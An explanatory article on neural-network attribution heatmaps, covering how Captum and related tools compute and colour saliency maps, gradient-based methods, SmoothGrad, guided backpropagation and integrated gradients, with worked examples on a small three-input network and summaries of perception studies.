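# Heatmaps, saliency maps, Captum and TensorBoard: showing which inputs drive a neural network's output

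## What a heatmap shows and how it is drawn

A heatmap is a picture that shows numbers as colours. People who work with neural networks lay heatmaps over a network's input, so that the colour on each pixel, word or measurement shows how much the network's output depended on it. A neural network is a program that turns an input into one or more scores using adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them, which a training procedure has set from examples. An image classifier, for example, turns a photograph into one score per category, such as "beagle" or "grass". Anyone can inspect the weights but will learn almost nothing from them about why a photograph scored high for "beagle". A heatmap with strong colour on the dog and none on the lawn suggests that the score depended on the dog. How far to trust it depends on the method that computed the numbers and, less obviously, on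 how someone chose to colour them.

Such a picture usually comes from several separate pieces of work that beginners confuse. An attribution method, such as those behind saliency maps, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, is a mathematical recipe for computing the scores. Captum is a free library that runs many of these methods on models written in PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) introduced the library, from Facebook AI, as a way to bring together methods that previously had patchy support in PyTorch. TensorBoard records and displays what a program sends it, but computes no attributions. For instance, the medical-imaging library MONAI has a function that takes an array of numbers, a step count and a label, and passes the array to TensorBoard as an image. TensorBoard displays the array in the same way whether it holds a brain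 scan or a heatmap of one.

### From an input to a set of scores

Captum's documentation opens with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, and produces two. Between input and output sit three hidden units, which are intermediate numbers. Each one is a weighted sum of the inputs passed through ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), a function that leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

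- h1 = ReLU(−4·x1 − 3·x2 − 2·x3)
- h2 = ReLU(−1·x1 + 0·x2 + 1·x3)
- h3 = ReLU(2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x3)
- first output = 1 − 3·h1 − 2·h2 − h3
- second output = 1 + h2 + 2·h3

This network is untrained. Its weights are consecutive whole numbers and its outputs have no real-world meaning, which makes it a good example for following the arithmetic.

The example runs the network on two random inputs. The second, to four decimals, is (0.6886, 0.0740, 0.8665). For h1 the weighted sum is −2.754 − 0.222 − 1.733 = −4.709, which ReLU turns into 0. For h2 it is −0.689 + 0.867 = 0.178, and for h3 it is 1.377 + 0.222 + 3.466 = 5.065. The first output is therefore 1 − 0 − 0.356 − 5.065 = −4.421. If all three inputs are zero, every hidden unit is zero and the first output is 1.

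A *feature* is one unit of the input that receives a score. It may be a pixel or a whole region in a photograph, a word in a text, or a column in a table.

The *target output* is the number being explained, usually the score of one class. Every heatmap is for one target output, though captions do not always name it. At the input above, the second output of the small network is 11.308, and all three features push it up, while the first output went down at the same input. Similarly, heatmaps for "beagle" and "grass" can differ for the same photograph.

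The *gradient* for a feature is the rate at which the target output changes when that feature changes very slightly. If x3 rises by 0.001, h2 rises by 0.001 and h3 by 0.004, so the first output falls by 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.006. The gradient for x3 is therefore −0.006 / 0.001 = −6. Strictly, a *saliency map* is a heatmap of the gradients, but many authors use the term for any attribution heatmap.

A *baseline* is a reference input that stands for a feature's absence. Captum's example uses three zeros. Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that for images, people commonly use a black image, a white image or the average of the two.

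An *attribution* is a set of scores, one per feature, measuring how much each contributed to the target output under a particular method. Moving from the baseline to the input takes the small network's first output from 1 to −4.421, a change of −5.421. Integrated gradients, a method that uses a baseline, divides this change among the features, and Captum prints the shares as 0, −0.222 and −5.199. The shares add up to the total change. This property is called *completeness*, and many methods lack it.

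In Captum's documentation, a positive score means that an input contributed towards the prediction, a negative score means that it contributed against it, and a zero means that it made no contribution. Here x1 scores zero, yet it feeds both active hidden units. It raises the first output by 1.377 through h2 and lowers it by the same amount through h3. A blank spot on a heatmap may therefore mean that the network ignored a feature or that the feature's effects cancelled.

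### From scores to colours

A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 scores under most methods, which score each pixel's red, green and blue values separately. That is too many to read as numbers, so they are drawn as a picture. The picture shows one colour per pixel, so the drawing step first merges each pixel's three scores into one. Captum's image-drawing function, `visualize_image_attr`, adds them, so a pixel with scores of 3, −3 and 0 gets 0 and is left blank. An example in *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for another attribution library, Zennit, drops the minus signs before adding, which gives the same pixel 6. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) tried four further rules in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, which compared attribution methods on photographs of barley kernels. For this pixel, the mean would give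 0, the largest score 3, the largest absolute score 3, and the root mean square 2.45. The last two rules can never give a negative number, so they erase the difference between support and opposition before the picture is coloured.

Suppose that, after merging, a patch of nine pixels has the scores 10, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −5. A colour scale has a fixed range, so the software divides the scores by some number to fit them to it. The table gives the colour strength of each score under four rules, with 1 or −1 for the strongest colour.

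| Rule | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep signs, divide by 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Keep signs, clip at 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Drop signs, divide by 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Negative scores only, divide by −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

Dividing every score by the largest, 10, leaves the 2s at a fifth of full colour, which a reader may miss on a pale scale. Clipping at 2 treats every higher score as 2, so the 2s appear at full colour but look the same as the 10. Clipping is useful because a few extreme pixels can make all the others too faint, but the clipped heatmap no longer shows how high the highest scores are.

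Dropping the signs is more misleading. The −5, the strongest evidence *against* the target output, becomes the second-strongest colour in the patch, in the same hue as the 10. A reader who takes colour as evidence for "beagle" will think that pixel supported the answer. A map without signs still shows where the output depended on the input, in either direction. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, saw the difference when they applied integrated gradients to images of handwritten digits. Maps without signs looked much the same for a trained network and for copies with randomised weights. When they drew positive and negative scores separately, parts of an "8" changed sign as the randomisation progressed. They were defending a method they had helped invent, and they tested only that method on one set of digits, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind their point.

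Captum's function drops the signs unless the user tells it otherwise. Its main options are these:

| Option | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `method` | `heat_map` | Colours alone. The alternatives lay the colours over a grey copy of the image, multiply the image by the scores, use the scores as opacity, or show only the original image |
| `sign` | `absolute_value` | Sizes without signs. The alternatives are `positive`, `negative` and `all`, which keeps both signs |
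| `outlier_perc` | 2 | Per cent of the total attribution, counted from the strongest score down, that gets full colour |
| `cmap` | depends on `sign` | Blues for absolute values, greens for positive, reds for negative, red through white to green for `all` |
| `alpha_overlay` | 0.5 | Opacity of the colours over the grey image |
| `show_colorbar` | off | A colour key under the picture |

So the default settings produce a blue map that doesn't distinguish positive from negative values and has no color key. Seldon's documentation for its explanation library, Alibi, lists a function with the same name and the same defaults for method, sign, clipping and opacity.

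The clipping option's 2 per cent is a share of the total attribution, not of the pixels. Captum sorts the scores by size, adds them up from the smallest, and stops when the running total reaches 98 per cent of the whole. The score at which it stops becomes the divisor. The sizes in the nine-pixel patch add up to 22, and the running total reaches 98 per cent of that, 21.56, only when the 10 is added, so nothing is clipped. A user would have to raise the option to about 70 to clip at 2. On a large image, the same rule can hide large differences between scores. If 10,000 pixels score 1 and a single pixel scores 100, that pixel holds just under 1 per cent of the total, so the divisor falls to 1 and all 10,001 pixels come out in the same blue.

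The `positive` and `negative` settings can also mislead. Captum discards the unwanted sign before it computes the divisor, so each map gets its own scale. With the default clipping, the positive map of the patch draws the 10 in full green and the negative map draws the −5 in full red, which makes the −5 look as strong as the 10. The `all` setting avoids this by putting both signs on one scale.

Colours and scales mean different things in different tools. In Captum, red marks inputs that count against the output. Zennit's default scale runs from blue (low) through white to red (high). Google Cloud's *Configure visualization settings for AutoML image classification* gives green for positive and pink for negative as the default for integrated gradients. An older version of MONAI's documentation describes a default that inverts the map's values, so that the largest becomes 0 and the smallest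 becomes 1. A reader who assumes that high means important would mistake the least important region of such a map for the most important.

Even a two-coloured scale can mislead if white does not mark zero. By default, Zennit fits the scale to each map's lowest and highest scores. The nine scores range from −5 to 10, so white falls at the midpoint, 2.5. The 2s then get a shade of blue, as the −5 does, even though they support the target output. Zennit's symmetric setting keeps white at zero, which makes it the right choice for signed scores.

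Some methods, including Grad-CAM, produce a coarse grid of scores that software must enlarge to the size of the image. If a 7-by-7 grid covers a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each score covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Plain enlargement would leave these squares visible. Linear interpolation, which MONAI uses by default, smooths them by filling the space between a 0 and a neighbouring 1 with values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which the method did not compute. The resulting smooth blob seems to follow an object's outline more closely than 49 scores could.

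The other step is to lay the map over the image. Captum's blended mode puts half-transparent colours over a grey copy of the image. This helps a reader see what lies under the colour, but the photograph's brightness also affects the map's shades. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), instead combined the scores across the colour channels and multiplied the original image's pixels by the result. A black pixel stays black whatever its score, so dark parts of an object stay dark in such a picture however much they mattered.

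For text, software can colour the background behind each word, so no overlay is needed. Captum uses green for words with positive scores and red for words with negative ones. Its text function does not scale the scores. It cuts them off at −1 and 1, so −1.5 and −5 get the same red unless the user scales them down first, and it leaves positive scores below 0.02 white.

### The same colours for large and small scores

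The rules so far apply to a single picture, but people mostly look at several, and then scaling is a bigger problem than the choice of colours. The first of the two inputs in Captum's example is (0.296, 0.517, 0.252), and integrated gradients gives its features scores of −0.592, −1.550 and −1.007. Dividing each input's scores by the largest absolute score for that input gives colour strengths of 0.38, 1 and 0.65 for the first input, and 0, 0.04 and 1 for the second. The strongest colour then represents an absolute score of 1.550 in one picture and 5.199 in the other. On a common scale, the strongest feature of the first input would reach only 0.30.

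Dividing all nine scores of the patch by a thousand leaves the picture exactly the same. Captum prints a warning when the divisor it uses to scale the scores is below 0.00001, but it still draws the map, and the warning is lost when the image is copied into a slide or a paper. In Sundararajan and Taly's figures, the sum of the scores shrank towards zero as they randomised more of the network, but every picture still ran from full black to full white, so they printed the sum under each one. This is easy to do, and for a method with completeness the sum is the difference between the target output and its value at the baseline.

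Tětková and colleagues recommend dividing every map in a set by the same number, the 99th percentile of all the scores in the set, so that a few extreme pixels don't determine the scale. This works for maps from one method, but different methods produce scores of very different magnitudes on the same image. To average maps from several methods, the team first transformed the scores in each map to follow the same bell-shaped distribution, which preserves the order of the pixels but discards the original magnitudes.

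Captum's image function calculates a new divisor on every call and has no option for setting one, so heatmaps drawn in separate calls are scaled separately. Joining the attribution arrays edge to edge and drawing them in one call gives them a common scale. Zennit accepts explicit lower and upper limits. Captum's time-series function uses one divisor for all the channels of a recording, so a heart-rate trace and a temperature trace drawn in separate panels share a scale.

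### How readers judge the colours

Drawing choices change the picture, and a few good experiments have tested whether they also change what people conclude. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps for photographs of objects. A third saw heatmaps, a third contour lines, and a third binary masks, which show every pixel above a threshold and hide the rest. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map, drawn with different limits or thresholds, and picked those that captured the object faithfully. The researchers deliberately chose imperfect maps, because a map that fits well or badly looks that way however it is drawn.

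The type of drawing made no significant difference on its own, but it changed how much a better fit increased acceptance. Fit is the area that the map and object share, divided by the area that they cover together. For every 0.1 improvement in fit, participants accepted about 0.8 more of the nine heatmaps and 0.85 more of the contour drawings, but only 0.44 more of the masks. Participants apparently discounted the faint regions of heatmaps, which a mask cannot show as faint. They also accepted more maps that spilled over the object than maps that covered too little of it, with averages of 3.6 and 2.4 versions out of nine.

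The limits also affected how people judged the maps. In heatmaps, the lower limit, below which everything gets the darkest colour, had the most effect. With masks and contours, participants preferred high thresholds for maps that extended beyond the object and low ones for maps that covered too little of it. Adjusting the threshold until a map "looks right" can therefore make a poorly placed map seem better than it is. The participants were mostly laypeople, and Zhao and colleagues asked them whether the map fitted the object, not whether the network used the object.

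In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words coloured in shades of red, and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, and the participants had only the colour to go by. Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, but other things affected them too. Among words of up to about eight letters, longer ones got higher ratings, presumably because they have larger coloured boxes. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. How a word's shade ranked among its neighbours' also affected its rating, in addition to the shade itself. One participant gave a word a 3 because it seemed to have the third-darkest of four highlights. Another gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear why a full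 stop should matter.

The team found the word-length effect again when they repeated the study with 25 German speakers, and again with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores. The effect of rank appeared in the second repeat but not in the German one. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also found the word-length effect, using sentences from Wikipedia and scores from SHAP, another attribution method, so the effect seems solid. None of these studies can measure how large a reader's error is, because no shade of red has a correct rating.

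Schuff and colleagues also tried replacing the colours with a small bar for each word, separate from the text and drawn on a scale with a fixed top and bottom. This removed the effect of word length but not the effect of rank, which the researchers had expected the fixed reference points to remove as well. Readers seem to compare the marks in a picture with one another even when the picture includes a scale.

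## Saliency maps from the gradient

The simplest way to get scores for a heatmap is to use the unmodified gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did this in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The network was convolutional, meaning that it slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. They reasoned that if a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. For small changes to a given image, a deep network's score behaves approximately like a weighted sum, and the gradient gives the weights.

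The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and choose a class score, usually the highest.
2. Run one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, but carry it on to the pixels. This gives a gradient for each pixel's red, green and blue values.
3. Drop the signs.
4. Keep the largest of the three values at each pixel and draw the result.

The three-input network from Captum's documentation is small enough to show the backward pass in full, at the input (0.6886, 0.0740, 0.8665). The first output is 1 − 3·h1 − 2·h2 − h3, so signals of −3, −2 and −1 travel back to the three hidden units. ReLU holds h1 at zero, and a tiny change in the input leaves it there, so the −3 stops. The other two signals continue to the inputs, multiplied by the weights on the way:

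- x1: (−2)(−1) + (−1)(2) = 2 − 2 = 0
- x2: (−2)(0) + (−1)(3) = −3
- x3: (−2)(1) + (−1)(4) = −6

The gradient is (0, −3, −6), and a saliency map would show strengths of 0, 3 and 6. As with integrated gradients, x1 scores zero because its two paths cancel.

The effects of x1 through h2 and h3 cancel only for small changes. The hidden unit h2 is at 0.178, and raising x1 by that much switches it off. If x1 rises by 0.3, the first 0.178 doesn't change the output, but the rest acts through h3 alone and lowers the output from −4.421 to −4.665.

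Simonyan and colleagues describe the bright pixels in a saliency map as those that need to change least to affect the score most. The map does not show which pixels produced the score. In a weighted sum, for example, a pixel with a value of zero adds nothing to the total, but it may have the largest weight and so be the brightest point on the map.

They nevertheless expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects. They took the brightest 5 per cent of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the darkest 30 per cent as a sample of the background's, then used a segmentation program to divide the image by colour. With five guesses per image, this method failed on 46.4 per cent of the test images in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained on marked object positions. That is a good result for a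 network trained only on category labels, although the colour segmentation contributed to it.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the feature's own value gives a different set of scores. On the small network they are 0 × 0.6886 = 0, −3 × 0.0740 = −0.222 and −6 × 0.8665 = −5.199. The gradient for x2 is half as large as that for x3, but its product is less than a twentieth as large because the value of x2 is so low.

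The gradient shows what a small change in a feature would do, while the product of the gradient and the input is meant to show how much the feature's present value added. For a weighted sum, the product is exactly that amount, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that people who work with linear models routinely inspect such products. On the small network, the products also equal the integrated-gradients scores that Captum prints, because its hidden units add no constant to their weighted sums. Shrinking the input towards zero therefore never switches a unit on or off, and the gradient stays the same all the way. Most networks do have such constants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a similar match between the products and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation on ReLU networks without constants.

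*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that multiplying the gradient by the image has side effects on photographs. If 0 stands for black, a black object stays dark in the map whatever its gradient, just as it does when software multiplies the image by the scores for display. The colour that disappears depends on how the programmer stored the image. Simonyan's network took values centred on zero, so an average shade would disappear instead. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which makes the map look sharper even where the gradient has no edge.

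### Saturation

Both kinds of score can be zero for the very feature that produced the output. The standard example, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2, a small change in x doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that gradient times input is also zero, since it is 0 × 2. Yet raising x, the only input, from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

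This is called *saturation*. The zero is correct for small changes but doesn't show how the output reached 1. Redundant evidence can have the same effect. Suppose a score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), where x1 stands for a beagle's ears and x2 for its muzzle, and both equal 1. Either alone would give a score of 1, so a small change to one makes no difference, and both get a gradient of zero. A saliency map of a photograph may therefore leave the strongest evidence blank and highlight something minor. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* identifies saturation as the reason gradient maps highlight irrelevant features, and proposes comparing the input with a baseline instead.

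### Why the maps look noisy

Gradient maps of deep networks tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over object and background alike. The network might depend on those pixels, or the gradient might vary so sharply between nearly identical images that its value at any one of them means little. Smilkov and colleagues favoured the second explanation. As an example, they moved one photograph gradually towards a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely.

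ReLU makes such swings possible because the gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off, and a deep network has many hidden units. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took networks with a single input and 200 hidden units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values of the input. Neighbouring values had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

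They explain this by counting paths. They assume that each input switches on half of the units in a layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Of the paths through a layer that are open for one input, only half are open for the other. After L layers the shared fraction is 1/2^L, which is also the correlation between the two gradients. For ten layers it is about 0.001. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry signals past each layer. With the usual rescaling between layers, it falls roughly as 1/√L, which gives 0.1 for 100 layers.

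Balduzzi and colleagues analyzed untrained networks with random weights, and they expect training to reduce the shattering. They were studying why deep networks are hard to train, not why heatmaps are speckled. Their result makes noisy maps unsurprising, but it doesn't show how much of the speckle on a trained classifier's map comes from shattering.

### SmoothGrad and its variants

If the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances, averaging it over a neighbourhood should help. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

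smoothed map = (1/n) × [M(x + ε1) + M(x + ε2) + … + M(x + εn)]

Here M is the gradient map, and each ε is a fresh sample of normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when σ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They saw little change beyond 50 copies, and 50 copies require 50 backward passes instead of one.

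On the small network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 switches h2 off in about 10 per cent of copies, and in those copies the gradient is (−2, −3, −4). The average over many copies is therefore about (−0.21, −3, −5.79). x1 now has a small score because the path through h2, which cancelled its effect, is off in some copies.

Captum offers two variants. SmoothGrad-squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. This table gives the values that each method approaches with many copies, along with the two unsmoothed methods:

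| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −0.22 | −5.20 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.21 | −3 | −5.79 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 0.42 | 9 | 33.9 |
| VarGrad | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

Neither variant keeps the signs. Squaring also exaggerates differences, so x3 goes from about twice x2 to almost four times x2. VarGrad scores x2 as zero because the gradient for x2 is −3 in every copy. VarGrad measures how unstable a gradient is, so anyone who reads it as a map of influence will wrongly conclude that x2 does not matter. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks (2024)* groups SmoothGrad with two later methods, NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the weights, and FusionGrad, which adds it to both the weights and the input.

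SmoothGrad's average estimates the gradient of the class score averaged over all noisy versions of the image, provided that the gradients keep their signs until they have been averaged. Smoothing therefore does more than clean up the picture, but it describes the network's behaviour around the photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly calls SmoothGrad slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient.

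Some of those noisy versions are not valid images. A white pixel already has the maximum value, so half of its noisy copies exceed the valid range unless the software corrects them. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values add noise of their own, and puts their proportion as high as 12.62 per cent.

The evidence that SmoothGrad's maps are better is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found the smoothed maps more coherent, meaning that the highlights stayed on the object. That would be a flaw if the network had used the background. They acknowledged that they had no correct map to compare with, and that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. They also found that networks trained on noisy images gave cleaner maps without smoothing. This supports their view that the speckle comes from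 the network's rough score function, but it doesn't show that the smoothed map is correct.

Smoothing does not fix saturation either. In the example with x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 reaches the sloping part of the function only when it falls five standard deviations below its mean, so the average gradient stays practically zero.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two other methods get cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass itself. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution to show which patterns in an image excite a network's hidden units. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that it worked poorly on their network, which had no max-pooling layers (layers that keep only the highest of several neighbouring values). They combined its rule with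 the gradient's and called the result guided backpropagation. The methods differ only in when they let a signal back through a ReLU. The table shows the results for the small network, including the first output multiplied by −1:

| Method | A signal passes if | First output | First output × −1 | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit is on | (0, −3, −6) | (0, 3, 6) | (3, 6, 9) |
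| Deconvolution | the signal is positive | (0, 0, 0) | (−12, −6, 0) | (3, 6, 9) |
| Guided backpropagation | both hold | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 6) | (3, 6, 9) |

For the first output, all the signals reaching the hidden units are negative, so the two altered rules block them and the map is empty. When the output changes sign, deconvolution passes a signal through h1 even though h1 is off, and gives its largest score to x1, whose gradient is zero. Springenberg and colleagues state that neither method computes a true gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* adds that both methods have the same problem with saturation as the gradient.

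On photographs, guided backpropagation produces crisp drawings of the object that seem far more convincing than a speckled gradient map. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why using a network with one layer of random filters. A filter is on at a patch of the image when the patch resembles it at least slightly, so the average of all the filters that are on looks like the patch. Guided backpropagation sends back only positive signals, so it adds up those filters and redraws the patch, whichever class the user asked about. In the plain gradient, about half the signals are negative, so the contributions cancel and only noise remains.

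With enough filters, guided backpropagation on a network with random weights provably returns approximately the input image. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. Deconvolution also recovers the image if the network has max-pooling, because pooling mostly selects active units. One network with random weights produced a recognisable drawing of a cat without having learned anything about cats.

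The proof covers random weights, but the team also tested VGG-16, a widely used trained classifier. For each of 10,000 photographs, they drew maps for two random classes and measured how much the maps differed. Gradient maps changed far more with the class than the other two did. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network called it a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the other two stayed almost the same. The team also randomized the weights of the last layers, which turn patterns into class scores, and this made little difference to guided backpropagation.

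Training does change these maps, since trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result a partial recovery of the image. This may be acceptable for finding out what a hidden unit responds to, as Springenberg's team intended, but it is a serious fault in a map meant to explain why the network chose "beagle".

### Class score or class probability

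Most classifiers end with the *softmax*, a function that turns class scores into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If z_c is the score of class c, its probability is p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_i), where the sum runs over all classes. The user can take the gradient of either number, and the maps may differ because a probability also depends on the other classes' scores. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relation, which one can write as:

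gradient of p_c = p_c × (gradient of z_c − Σ p_i × gradient of z_i)

If the small network's two outputs, −4.421 and 11.308, are class scores, the first class has a probability of about 0.00000015. The gradient of its score is (0, −3, −6) and that of the other score is (3, 6, 9), so the difference is (−3, −9, −15). The gradient of the probability is this difference multiplied by 0.00000015. The feature x1 has no effect on the first class's score, but it affects that class's probability because it raises the other class's score.

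The scores are also tiny. The largest is about two millionths, small enough to trigger the warning in Captum's image function. The second class has a probability of almost 1, and its gradient is just as small, with the signs reversed. When a network is confident, its probabilities are saturated, so they barely respond to the input even where its class scores still do.

Simonyan's team preferred the class score because a probability can rise just because the other scores fall. Sarpong and Commey also treat the score as the standard target. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every class score can change the score's gradient while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. For instance, adding 3·x2 to both outputs of the small network changes the first score's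 gradient to (0, 0, −6), which removes x2 from the map even though the predictions are identical for every input.

The gradient of a score can be almost anything, so it is odd that real networks produce maps with recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients reflect how typical an image is of its class, which the network learns without being explicitly trained to, rather than how the network tells classes apart. In their experiments on small images, the maps improved when they trained networks to match each class's typical appearance more closely and got worse when they weakened the match. Strengthening the match also lowered accuracy from 78.01 to 72.20 per cent.

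Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the network is confident. They also tried the logarithm of the probability and rarely saw a difference. For a plain gradient map, taking the logarithm only divides the whole map by p_c, so the two maps are identical after scaling. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers (2025)* proves that Grad-CAM's probability maps are also built from differences between class-score maps, which can remove regions that support a rival class. Tests have not settled whether to use probabilities or scores. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the results of gradient methods varied considerably between the two targets, although scores located the relevant region better.

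To explain why the network scored one class above another, the difference between the two scores is a better target than either score alone. On the small network, the gradient of this difference is (−3, −9, −15). It does not shrink as the network grows more confident, and adding the same function to both scores does not change it.

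## Attribution against a baseline: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

A gradient shows the effect of a tiny change to a feature, which may be almost zero when the score is saturated. But people who ask why a photograph scored high for "beagle" usually want to know what accounts for the difference between its score and the score of an input with no dog in it. This second input is called the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, in which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients, compares using a baseline to the way people assign blame. Someone who blames an accident on ice is comparing it with what would have happened without ice.

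### Integrated gradients

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and collects the gradient on the way. For feature i its score is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the target output, x the input and x′ the baseline. At α = 0 the network sees the baseline, at α = 1 it sees the input, and with a black baseline the points between are dimmed copies of the photograph. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance the feature travels.

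In the saturated example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 on the second half, so the score is 2 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1. The beagle's ears and muzzle, which both had a gradient of zero, get 0.5 each.

On the three-input network, the gradient stays at (0, −3, −6) along the whole path from a baseline of zeros to the input. The scores are therefore (0, −0.222, −5.199). They sum to −5.421, which is the network's output at the input (−4.421) minus its output at the baseline (1).

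A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

With m = 5 steps, the saturated example has gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25 the result is 0.96. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The scores should sum to F(x) − F(x′), so a user can check the total and add steps if the two differ. Captum reports this difference as the convergence delta.

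### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. They therefore began with properties that any method should have, which they call axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this in the saturated example.
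- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however their layers are arranged.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the target output. The −0.222 for x2 is a drop of 0.222 in that output, and a user can add up the scores in a region to get that region's share. But completeness constrains only the total. An absurd rule that gives the whole difference in output to the first pixel that differs from the baseline would satisfy all three axioms. A further axiom, often called *dummy*, excludes this rule by requiring a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. Integrated gradients satisfies both dummy and *linearity*, under which the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

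The three axioms do not guarantee stable scores either. Suppose the output is the larger of x1 and x2, and both are 0 in the baseline. At (1.001, 1), x1 gets the entire score because it is larger all along the line from the baseline to the input. At (1, 1.001), x2 gets it. Changing each input by a thousandth moves the entire score from one feature to the other, though the output is 1.001 in both cases. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a common class of functions on which integrated gradients can be hypersensitive in this way.

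### Whether the axioms single out the method

The original paper made a stronger claim about *path methods*, which collect gradients along a route from baseline to input that need not be straight. It argued that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. Both claims are wrong as stated, but mathematicians have since repaired them.

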